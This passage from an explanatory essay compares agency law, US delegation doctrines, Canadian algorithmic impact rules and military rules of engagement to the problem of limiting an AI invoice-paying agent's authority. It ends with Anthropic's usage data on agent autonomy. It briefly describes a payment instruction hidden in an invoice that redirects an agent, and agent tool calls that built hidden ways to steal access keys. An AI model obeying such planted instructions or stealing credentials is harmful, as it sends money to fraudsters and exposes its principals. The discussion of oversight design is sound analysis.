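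Desai and Riedl would therefore use agency law as a list of goals to meet and harms to avoid, and build the limits into software. One method is to control the interfaces that connect an agent to other systems. A bank's interface can refuse a $150,000 payment even if the agent classifies it as authorized. Because the interface can't determine whether the principal would want a $900 payment, they also propose adding agency law's duty of loyalty to the values that developers train AI agents to follow.

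## How does public law limit officials when the question is large?

Like the company with the invoices, legislatures can't settle every detail themselves, so they leave some decisions to officials who know more or can act faster. US law limits these officials in two ways, and both become stricter as the power gets larger. The nondelegation doctrine limits how much power Congress may delegate, and the major questions doctrine limits how much power courts will assume it has delegated. Canada's government instead sorts automated decision systems into levels before anyone uses them.

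### The intelligible principle

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, which may not pass that power on. But Congress may let an agency work out how to apply a law if the law contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, a phrase from a 1928 case about customs duties. Courts usually look for a general policy, and for boundaries clear enough that the public can tell whether the agency has stayed within them.

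In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court said that the acceptable amount of discretion varies with the scope of the power. Congress must give more guidance on rules that affect the whole national economy than on a technical matter, such as which grain stores count as "country elevators". Even so, the Court upheld a law that gave only short guidance, telling the Environmental Protection Agency to set air quality standards at levels "requisite to protect the public health". The Court read "requisite" to mean no lower and no higher than necessary.

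The Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. One statute let the President ban the transport of certain oil without stating when or why he should. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for industries across the country, with few restrictions. A Harvard Law Review note, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls the doctrine "remarkably lax".

In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the challengers asked the Supreme Court for a firmer limit. Telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate each quarter, and in early 2022 it was 25.2% of a company's expected revenue. Consumers' Research, a non-profit organisation, argued that these payments were taxes and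 that Congress must set a number, such as a cap or a fixed rate, whenever it lets an agency raise a tax.

The Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. Justice Kagan pointed out for the majority that the proposed rule would let Congress authorise the FCC to collect up to $5 trillion, vastly more than the subsidies cost, but would forbid a tight verbal limit. The statute already had such a limit because it required the payments to be "sufficient" for the programme, which Kagan read as a ceiling as well as a floor. If someone asks a friend to order sufficient food for five people and 500 pizzas arrive, the friend has not followed the instruction. The ceiling works because the statute also lets the FCC subsidise only services that are affordable, widely used and essential to education, health or safety.

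*Consumers' Research* therefore left the intelligible principle unchanged, and the Regulatory Review's *Constitutional Continuity in a Time of Change* calls the opinion a "ringing reaffirmation" of the earlier cases.

The invoice company's $1,000 cap has the weakness that Kagan described. An agent that pays $900 on a $60 telephone bill stays under the cap, but it would break a rule that limited payments to what the order and the delivery note support. The second rule's drawback is that somebody has to compare the documents.

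The case also concerned a private company that runs the fund and estimates its costs each quarter. The FCC reviews these estimates and publishes a rate, which takes effect unless the FCC changes it within 14 days. A lower court suspected that the FCC had in effect handed the decision to the company. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the FCC sets the company's rules and can revise its figures. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FCC has formal authority. Whether it also has real authority depends on how closely it examines the figures. The same would be true of a clerk who had 14 days to object to an AI agent's payments.

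### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, officials who claim a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. Vague words are not enough, even if their ordinary meaning could cover the power. The doctrine concerns whether Congress has delegated the power, while the nondelegation doctrine covers whether Congress may do so at all.

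| Case | Words in the statute | Power that officials claimed |
|---|---|---|
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "safe and healthful working conditions" | Imposing a vaccine mandate on 84 million people |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | "best system of emission reduction" | Forcing a nationwide move away from coal |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | "waive or modify" | Cancelling $430 billion of student debt |

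The officials lost all three cases. Justice Kavanaugh, who supports the doctrine, has listed four things courts consider when deciding whether a broadly worded statute is clear enough: whether officials are using an old law for a new purpose, how they have read it in the past, whether the subject is within the agency's expertise, and whether the wording is indirect.

Justice Gorsuch argues that courts have applied a similar rule for centuries, including to private agents. In 1765, an English judge, Lord Camden, rejected a minister's warrant to seize an author's papers. According to one report, he expected the law to be "clear in proportion as the power is exorbitant". In an Alabama case from 1857, a town with the right to grant liquor licences charged $1,000 for one. The court held that this price amounted to a ban on selling liquor, which the town's charter did not expressly allow. Similarly,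 an AI agent allowed to question a supplier's bills could question every one of them and in effect stop paying the supplier.

### The tariff case

*Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which the Supreme Court decided on 20 February 2026, shows how much judges can disagree about what is clear. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President "regulate … importation" after declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat. President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs of 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and at least 10% on goods from all trading partners. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%.

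The Court held, by six votes to three, that the law does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts gave two kinds of reason, but only one had majority support.

All six justices in the majority accepted that an ordinary reading of the 1977 statute excludes tariffs. A tariff is a tax, and the Government could not name any other statute in which the power to "regulate" includes the power to tax. The 1977 statute also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax. When Congress lets the President impose tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and adds limits. Justice Kagan noted that the statute's nine verbs and eleven objects make 99 combinations, such as blocking a transfer or prohibiting an acquisition, and that none of the 98 besides the one in dispute raises revenue.

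Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, but only Gorsuch and Justice Barrett joined that part of his opinion. The three stressed that no President had used the law for tariffs in almost half a century. They also compared the stakes with those of earlier cases. The Government had cited projections that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion, and had said that trade agreements that relied on them could be worth $15 trillion. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the doctrine unnecessary because the Government lost under the normal rules of interpretation. Jackson would also have consulted the committee reports that accompanied the law.

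The dissenters, Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito, did not reject the doctrine either. Kavanaugh argued that the statute was clear enough, partly because a court had upheld President Nixon's 1971 tariffs under identical words in an earlier law. He also argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. In his view, it would make little sense for the statute to let the President block all Chinese goods in an emergency but not charge a $1 tariff on them.

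Roberts replied that tariffs differ from import bans in kind, not degree, because they raise money from American importers. Similarly, a company that lets its agent reject a supplier's bill has not necessarily let it charge the supplier a $1 fee, even though the fee would hurt the supplier less.

The Government also argued that courts should read emergency laws broadly because these laws are meant to let the President respond to the unforeseen. Roberts rejected this, quoting an earlier justice's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Dozens of emergencies under the 1977 law are still in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

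### The babysitter

Barrett and Gorsuch have both applied the doctrine but disagree about its basis. Gorsuch regards it as a rule that protects Congress's constitutional role, so it can override even a natural reading of a statute. Barrett thinks it helps courts find the most natural reading, because sensible people do not expect a vague instruction to cover something enormous.

Barrett had illustrated this in *Biden v. Nebraska* with a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children to an amusement park, where they spend two days on rollercoasters and a night in a hotel. Barrett thought the trip probably went beyond the instruction unless something else in the context supported it. Gorsuch objects that rollercoasters are fun, so ordinary language alone can't exclude the trip. He argues that the trip seems wrong because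 people already believe that someone acting for others needs clear permission to do something extraordinary. If one parent had left the children with the other, the same trip might have been fine.

Tobia, Walters and Slocum tested the example on US adults recruited online in *Major Questions, Common Sense?* (2024). They analysed answers from 475 people, who each read one of five versions of the story. In every version, the parent gave the babysitter a credit card and said to use it to make sure the children enjoyed their weekend. Participants said whether the babysitter had followed or violated the instruction, and rated the babysitter's response from 1 (completely unreasonable) to 7 (completely reasonable).

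| What the babysitter did | Said it violated the instruction | Average reasonableness |
|---|---|---|
| Bought pizza and ice cream and rented a film to watch together | 0% | 6.84 |
| Played card games and left the credit card unused | 49% | 5.83 |
| Took the children to an amusement park and a hotel | 8% | 4.68 |
| Rented a film that only the babysitter watched | 85–89% | 3.32 |
| Hired an entertainer who brought a live alligator to the house | 10% | 3.12 |

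(The article gives two figures for the film that only the babysitter watched.)

Most participants therefore disagreed with Barrett about the trip. They also distinguished between following the instruction and acting reasonably. About 90% thought the alligator complied with the instruction, although they rated it the least reasonable choice. The card games were much more sensible, but about half thought they broke the instruction, presumably because the babysitter never used the credit card. Judgments about violation correlated more strongly with the instruction's literal meaning (0.67) than with its purpose (0.49). Judgments about reasonableness correlated strongly with purpose (0.63).

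An AI agent that checks only whether an action is within its instructions could therefore hire the alligator. The parent would probably also want it to ask whether the action is a sensible way to achieve what she wanted. Agency law combines the two questions by requiring the agent to reasonably believe that the principal wants the act.

Josh Blackman and Ilan Wurman, legal commentators who defend the doctrine, suggested that the researchers should have asked parents, who know what hiring a babysitter involves. Tobia and colleagues ran a further study and found that the results did not depend on whether participants were parents or had hired a babysitter. They also argue that judges who look for a law's ordinary meaning should care how ordinary readers understand it, and the parent in this story is the lawgiver rather than a reader.

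Another weakness of the experiment is that every version ended with the children having fun. Participants were judging a success, and might have been stricter if the alligator had bitten someone. The results also do little to undermine Gorsuch's version of the doctrine, which rests on the Constitution instead of ordinary language. In the tariff case, Barrett denied ever claiming that common sense alone could explain the doctrine. She also relies on legal conventions and on Congress's role under the Constitution.

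Wurman offers a different defence, that people find the same text less clear when more depends on it. Tobia and colleagues tested this by giving 469 people a story about Bob, who has money to deposit and believes his bank opens on Saturdays. In one version little depends on the deposit, and in the other an important cheque will bounce without it. When the stakes were low, 95% agreed that Bob knew the bank would be open, compared with 86% when they were high. Participants also read one of four rules about opening hours, such as "The bank is closed on Sundays", and said whether it was clear that the bank was open on Saturday. The stakes made no detectable difference to their answers about the rules.

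Wurman relayed Ryan Doerfler's objection that participants had judged whether the rule was clear to them, although Bob was the one with something to lose. Tobia and colleagues reply that the philosophers' original examples also ask readers to judge someone else's situation. They add that if clarity depended on the reader's own stakes, two judges could properly disagree about whether the same law was clear.

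If AI agents read instructions as these participants did, telling an agent to ask whenever an instruction is unclear may not produce more questions as the stakes rise. "Pay what we owe" looks as clear for a $200,000 bill as for a $20 one. Misreading the instruction would cost more with the larger bill, so the company has to tell the agent to ask about large bills even when the instruction seems clear.

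### Canada's impact levels

Canada's rules on automated decision-making can cover a system that only advises an official. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the rules apply to systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning any that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

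The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts a system into use, and to publish the results. The assessment produces a percentage score, which places the system in one of four impact levels. The department must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Giving an AI agent access to a new tool would be an obvious reason for a review.

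The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* covers effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and on ecosystems. An older edition described decisions with little or no impact as reversible and brief, and those with very high impact as irreversible and perpetual. The newer edition also covers the setting in which the system operates and the risks of the data it uses.

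Each level has its own list of safeguards. As first issued in 2019, the directive let systems at the two lower levels decide without direct human involvement but required a person to make the final decision at the two higher levels. Outside experts may also have to review a system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* allows reviewers from universities, other governments, civil society or private firms, and recommends consulting affected groups where possible for levels 2 to 4.

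The score depends on the department's own answers, so a department that wants to avoid the stricter safeguards has a reason to score just below a boundary, as procurement officials did with contract values. Publication lets outsiders challenge the answers, but it doesn't reveal whether the official who makes the final decision examines the case or accepts the system's recommendation.

The levels also apply to a whole system rather than to each decision. An invoice agent that pays both a $20 courier bill and a $200,000 bill for a packing machine would get one level, which would be too strict for the courier bill or too lax for the machine. The company could avoid this by running two agents with different permissions or by giving each payment its own level.

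### Limits before and after the act

A court that reads a vague law narrowly can deal with claims that nobody foresaw when the law was written. But officials may not learn the limit until long after they act. The tariff decision came about a year after the first tariffs. The six justices who accept the major questions doctrine split evenly over whether the statute was clear enough, so an official who tried to obey the doctrine could not have been sure of the result.

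Congress's other tariff laws set graded limits in advance. One allows a temporary surcharge of at most 15% for 150 days. Another allows tariffs of up to 50%, only after a federal commission investigates, holds public hearings and reports its findings. Kagan argued that the Government's reading of the 1977 law would let any President avoid these limits by declaring an emergency. A company should likewise make clear that a vague instruction to "keep suppliers happy" does not override its agent's $1,000 cap.

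Gorsuch points out that private principals can withdraw an agent's authority more easily than Congress can. If a court reads a law too broadly, Congress may need enough votes to override a presidential veto to take the power back. A company can change its AI agent's permissions the same afternoon. It can therefore give loose instructions where mistakes are easy to reverse, such as how to sort incoming bills. But withdrawing authority won't recover $200,000 already paid to a fraudster, and no court will order an AI agent to repay it.

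The company needs limits that apply before the agent takes a costly or irreversible action. It can still borrow the idea of clear authorisation by having software refuse certain actions unless someone has specifically approved them, as Claude Code's automated reviewer already does with many risky actions.

A list of levels will also have gaps. Suppose the company has set limits for payments, loans and new bank accounts, and its agent could cut the price of packing film by signing a three-year exclusive contract. No payment is due yet, so none of the limits applies, and the instruction to "keep costs down" arguably covers the contract. A default rule requiring specific permission for large commitments would make the agent ask first.

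## How do militaries limit discretion over the use of force?

Armed forces also give subordinates loose instructions and reserve some grave decisions for senior people. They work under worse conditions than the company with the invoices, because a mistake can kill someone and the person deciding may have less than a minute. Their rules of engagement are orders on when, where and how troops may use force.

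In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves standing rules, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, issues them. Commanders at every level then write rules for their own missions. These must comply with the law and can be stricter than the rules of the commanders above them, but not looser.

Under the U.S. military's standing rules, a commander abroad may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless it requires approval from above or a mission-specific rule, called a supplemental measure, restricts it. For example, a supplemental measure might forbid artillery fire near a hospital. Inside the United States, troops generally need approval for any weapon or tactic that the rules do not already allow. A few decisions always stay at the top. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, no matter how much a submarine captain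 knows about the target.

The standing rules leave self-defence decisions to the people under attack. Unit commanders always have the right and the obligation to defend their unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Individuals may also defend themselves, unless their unit commander directs otherwise. The people under attack usually know the most about the threat, and they could be killed while waiting for permission.

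An exception this broad can come to cover ordinary operations. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* argues that imprecise definitions in the standing rules have led many people to think that self-defence is the legal basis for ordinary combat. In 2021 the New York Times reported that a US special operations unit in Syria had come to claim self-defence for about 80% of the air strikes it called in, according to an Air Force officer who reviewed them. Strikes in self-defence could avoid much of the usual checking. If the company lets its agent exceed a cap in emergencies, it should count how often the agent declares an emergency.

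### Approval that rises with expected harm

Before a planned air strike, US analysts estimate the harm to civilians in stages. They first confirm the target and check whether any civilian building is within range of the blast. If one is, they consider whether a smaller bomb, a different fuse or another direction of attack would spare it. If those changes don't remove the risk, they estimate how many civilians would die. When the estimate is above a set number, a more senior commander must approve the strike.

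During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians needed approval from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. Michael Gordon reported in the New York Times that July that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved them all. The approval may have been a formality, or commanders may have proposed only the strikes they expected him to accept. It would be more useful to know how many strikes planners redesigned or dropped to avoid needing his approval. Planners could also avoid it by lowering an estimate of 32 deaths to 29, much as Colombian officials lowered their estimates of contract values.

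The estimate covers only the civilians that planners know about. *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) describes a 2010 raid in Afghanistan in which US Rangers fired accurately at a fighter, but some of the bullets passed through him and hit a woman the Rangers couldn't see behind him.

### Looser and tighter firing rules

An air-defence crew rarely has time to ask commanders about each aircraft, so commanders change the rule for all aircraft at once. US and NATO forces use three settings for this rule, and the company could use something similar for its invoice agent.

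| Setting | What the crew may fire at | A version for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything it has not identified as friendly | Pay any bill unless something marks it as suspect |
| Weapons tight | Only what it has identified as hostile | Pay only bills that match an order, a delivery note and a known account |
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a direct order | Pay nothing unless a person orders it |

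A crew that can't identify an aircraft may shoot at it under weapons free but not under weapons tight. A commander might choose weapons free when an attack is likely and no friendly aircraft are flying, and weapons tight when many friendly aircraft are flying.

The company might move its agent from free to tight for a week after learning that someone had hacked a supplier's email. That one decision would cover hundreds of payments without an approval prompt for each.

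### Mission command

Mission command is a doctrine in which commanders state the aim and the reason for it, and leave the method to subordinates. It grew out of the nineteenth-century Prussian army, where officers recognised that events would make detailed orders out of date. The US Army, which has its own version, expects subordinates to depart from the plan when it no longer serves the commander's aim.

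Suppose a lieutenant has orders to hold a bridge until noon so that refugees can cross. If she finds that the enemy could wade across the river a kilometre upstream, she can move half her platoon there without asking. But she may need a general's approval to shell the village on the far bank.

These rules are compatible because the two decisions differ in who has the relevant knowledge and where the harm falls. The lieutenant knows more about the river than anyone above her, and if she positions her troops badly, most of the harm falls on her own mission. Shelling the village might protect her platoon, but it would harm the villagers and might harm other units for weeks afterwards.

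Felter and Shapiro estimated this wider harm in earlier work with colleagues. In Iraq, a typical incident in which coalition forces harmed civilians led to about two more insurgent attacks in the district over the next two weeks, and about 1.6 fewer tips from the public across the province in the following week. A military study in Afghanistan found that attacks on coalition forces stayed higher for fourteen weeks after those forces killed civilians. A platoon that weighs only its own safety will therefore want more firepower than its general does, a difference economists call bias, but it has no such reason to disagree with the general about where to position itself.

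### The 2009 directive in Afghanistan

In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, issued a directive restricting air strikes, artillery and other heavy weapons. Under the policy, which became known as "courageous restraint", he expected leaders at every level to limit air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to be hurt. He accepted that restraint would put troops at risk, but argued that they would be in far greater danger if they alienated Afghans.

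McChrystal tightened the limits on heavy weapons but still relied on mission command. "I cannot prescribe the appropriate use of force for every condition", he wrote in his directive, and he told troops to act according to his intent. The directive did not explicitly take away their right to defend themselves.

In January 2010, a crowd in Helmand province threw rocks and bricks at US Marines after a rumour spread that Americans had defaced a Koran. Several Marines suffered concussions. Their rules of engagement allowed them to escalate, but none did, and the crowd left when it learned that the Taliban had planted the rumour. Over the next few months, the unit was among the most successful in Afghanistan at finding roadside bombs, largely because local people told the Marines where the bombs were.

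Data from the force are consistent with this. It killed or wounded about one civilian for every 25 combat incidents before the directive, and about one for every 50 afterwards. Felter and Shapiro also report that civilian casualties attributed to American, NATO and Afghan government forces fell by 28% in the following year, and that deaths from air attacks fell by more than a third.

These figures can't show how much of the fall the directive caused. The rate began to drop in late May, before McChrystal formally took command in mid-June and several weeks before the directive. Felter and Shapiro attribute the drop to the command's new emphasis on civilian casualties. If they are right, stating the aim may have mattered as much as the written limits. But the figures come from the force's own records of one war over 13 months, with no comparison group. Felter had also led the team responsible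 for explaining the commander's intent to the troops, so he was not a neutral observer.

The fall in the rate per incident is probably not due to troops recording more minor skirmishes. That would have lowered the insurgents' rate too, but theirs stayed at about 0.15 civilian casualties per incident.

The directive may not have made Afghan civilians safer overall. Insurgents caused most civilian deaths, and total deaths rose sharply that year. Felter and Shapiro think the restrictions probably contributed to the rise, because they protected the Taliban as well as civilians.

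The effect on soldiers is even harder to isolate. Coalition deaths rose from about 520 in 2009 to about 710 in 2010, according to the independent count iCasualties. But the United States was also sending tens of thousands more troops to Afghanistan then, many to areas where the Taliban was strongest.

Soldiers complained about limits on their use of force. A Ranger platoon with a badly wounded man was taking fire from a compound, and its weapons couldn't break the walls. The platoon asked for a missile from a helicopter overhead, but its superiors refused and ordered it to withdraw. A British sergeant in Helmand agreed that earlier operations had killed too many civilians, but complained that "courageous restraint is a lot easier to say than to implement". Another Ranger commander thought his men complied largely because they feared getting their unit into trouble.

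General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in July 2010 and revised the directive. He kept the emphasis on avoiding civilian deaths but gave equal weight to protecting troops. He also barred subordinate commanders from adding restrictions.

The ban on extra restrictions addressed a problem that can arise in any hierarchy. If the finance director sets the invoice agent's cap at $1,000, a department head might cut it to $500 to be safe, and a team leader might then cut it to $250. The cap would be a quarter of what the director intended, although nobody had decided to reduce it that much. The director can prevent this by setting a minimum for the cap as well as a maximum.

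### The Patriot shootings

The Patriot is a US air-defence system that detects and classifies incoming aircraft and missiles, and can fire at them automatically. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

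A British Ministry of Defence inquiry found that the system's criteria for such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The operators had learned to react quickly and trust the system. They also lacked a full picture of the air traffic around them because their own communications equipment was still in transit.

Soon afterwards, a US F-16 pilot who had been warned of a radar lock fired at the source, which turned out to be a Patriot radar. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, writes in *Army of None* that headquarters had ordered the battery to ready its launchers. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

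The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions in a war where some 60 Patriot batteries were deployed. The Patriot system had millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft, so even an error rate of one in a million would have produced several errors.

In the Tornado case, human approval added little because the operators were judging the system's classification mostly from the system's own display. In the earlier test for whether a check is worthwhile, q, the share of errors the check catches, would be close to zero for this kind of error. Another minute might not have helped much, but a link to headquarters could have. In the F/A-18 case, the people in charge apparently did not realise that their order would launch a missile. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, along with better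 software, displays and training. Three incidents don't show how often operators correctly overruled the system, so they don't establish that human supervision usually fails.

### US policy on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator selects the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon, although the weapon may find and track them. The categories depend mainly on the operator's role (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

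An operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a particular formation of tanks, but selecting every tank of a certain model would be too general. Similarly, a clerk who approves "all courier bills" instead of forty listed bills leaves most of the choice of what to pay to the agent.

Both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment in advance, by deciding where to use the weapon and for how long, so a person doesn't have to approve every shot. The weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

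Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. A substantial change to the software, mission, targets or surroundings requires new reviews. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

The directive requires testing to be sufficient given the possible consequences of attacking the wrong target, so the amount of testing depends on the stakes. A weapon could achieve the lowest possible risk by never firing, but the directive doesn't require risk to be that low.

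Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against very fast attacks, or against many missiles at once, do not need the senior reviews if an operator supervises them and they target only objects. A Patriot in automatic mode appears to qualify. Aircraft count as objects even when they carry people, as the ones that Patriots shot down in 2003 did. Exempt weapons must still pass testing and legal review.

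The directive doesn't apply to autonomous cyber capabilities at all, so it would not cover an AI agent that attacks computer networks.

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this was the first time the directive had been on a fixed revision cycle. On 24 July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending and recommended tighter definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

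President Trump's national security memorandum on AI calls for faster adoption of the technology but keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for using it lawfully. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places this accountability in the military chain of command rather than with external regulators.

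In a letter to the Defense Secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid update could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He also asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. Congress may put the main requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment", into law. A Senate committee included it in its draft defence bill in June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

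The Pentagon may have trouble enforcing its own rules. In October, Eisner (2026) described a congressional watchdog's finding that some AI weapons projects did not closely follow the department's AI guidelines (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). By February, the office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and other autonomous systems to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

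### Which military methods suit AI agents?

Mission command depends on training that the commander knows and has helped to shape. In *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces*, Martins (1994) called rules of engagement "a matter of training, not lawyering". Felter and Shapiro likewise emphasise that soldiers under stress fall back on what they have practised. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) tells lawyers and the officers who plan operations to learn each other's work, so that troops get rules they can use.

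A company that buys an AI agent hasn't trained it and may not know how it will act when its instructions don't settle what to do. Reminders may not solve this, since the effect of the one in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests soon wore off. Before giving the agent an instruction that leaves room for judgment, the company could run its own exercises, such as sending it fake bills with forged bank details.

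McChrystal thought the soldiers who best understood the need for restraint were those who had spent a long time among Afghans. An AI agent that starts each session afresh can't build up such experience unless someone gives it good records of past dealings. Its instructions may therefore need to explain things an experienced clerk would already know, such as that a small supplier depends on prompt payment.

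An AI agent can't be punished for breaking the rules in the way a soldier can. But the Ranger commander's account suggests that fear of blame can also make people too cautious. The company can at least make a named person responsible for the agent's permissions, as the Pentagon makes commanders responsible for their weapons.

Soldiers must also refuse clearly unlawful orders, so people at any level of the chain of command can stop one. AI models refuse some requests too, but if one copy of a model obeys a bad order, the other copies probably would as well. An agent that refuses a bad instruction from its principal might still follow a payment instruction that a fraudster has hidden in an invoice. A bank interface that blocks the payment would give the company a more independent check.

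Most AI agents face less time pressure than an air-defence system, so there is less reason to let them act without approval. A missile may arrive in a minute, but an agent dealing with a supplier can usually wait until morning for a person to decide. The closest business equivalent to air defence is an agent that freezes a stolen card or disconnects a hacked computer. The company could let it take these steps without asking, but require a person's approval for anything that can't be undone quickly.

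The right rule for lost communications also depends on the job. An air-defence crew that stops firing whenever its radio fails could let a real missile through, but if the invoice agent can't reach its approval system, it can usually hold the payment at the cost of a late fee. The company should decide in advance which payments are exceptions, such as wages due that day to accounts it has paid before, and cap their total.

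## What limits do people set on AI agents in practice?

Most of the evidence comes from programmers, and much of it from users of one product, Anthropic's Claude Code. Programmers tend to be somewhat stricter about actions they consider dangerous, but an agent's freedom seems to depend more on the user than on the action.

### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

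Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop. Anthropic thinks new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and part of the rise in auto-approval may just be people changing a default they disliked.

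The agent's longest turns also grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January. More freedom did not obviously lead to worse work. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Interrupting does little to limit fast or irreversible actions. A clerk who watches the invoice agent match forty bills can stop it when it picks the wrong order, but can't stop a payment it sent a second ago. Users also rarely interrupted because of danger. They most often did so to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists involves a risky action.

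### Risk, autonomy and complexity

Anthropic also studied a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or sending a message. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for both risk and autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant there would be no consequences if something went wrong, and a 10 meant the call could cause substantial harm. Autonomy scores were low when the agent seemed to follow explicit instructions and high when it seemed to act independently. The researchers grouped similar calls and averaged each group's scores.

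| What the agents did | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Built hidden ways to steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moved sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieved patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Released bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Traded cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sent meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

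Apart from the first row, which probably consists largely of security tests, the riskier actions in this table had less autonomy. But Anthropic chose these groups because they scored high on one scale or the other, and that alone can make two unrelated scores look negatively correlated. Anthropic also found few groups that scored high on both, but this is weak evidence that riskier actions get less autonomy, because high-risk groups were rare anyway. If 5% of groups were high-risk, 20% were highly autonomous and the two were unrelated, only 1% would be both.

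Anthropic treats the scores as comparisons, not exact measurements, and some are debatable even as comparisons. For example, the cryptocurrency trades scored lower for risk than the bug fixes, although a trader usually can't reverse a bad trade and a programmer can often undo a bad fix by restoring the previous version of the application. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

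Claude judged 0.8% of the calls irreversible, or about 8,000 in the sample. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where one job can involve dozens of file edits, so the share of jobs with an irreversible step could be much higher. If every job consisted of 124 reversible calls and one email to a customer, every job would include an irreversible step even though only 0.8% of calls were irreversible.

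A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The true shares are probably lower, because Claude sometimes detected a person's involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who grant more freedom.

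Complexity is different from stakes, so this finding doesn't show that people supervise less when more is at stake. Changing a supplier's bank details takes one step and could send $200,000 to a fraudster. Comparing a year of payments with the bank's records takes thousands of steps, but an agent that can only read those records can do little damage. A clerk might also let an agent do thirty steps of a complex job unchecked and review only the payment at the end, which could be good supervision even though nobody would check most of the calls. To find out whether people narrow discretion as stakes rise, researchers would need to know how often a person approved the 8,000 irreversible calls, which Anthropic did not publish.

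### What users' settings show

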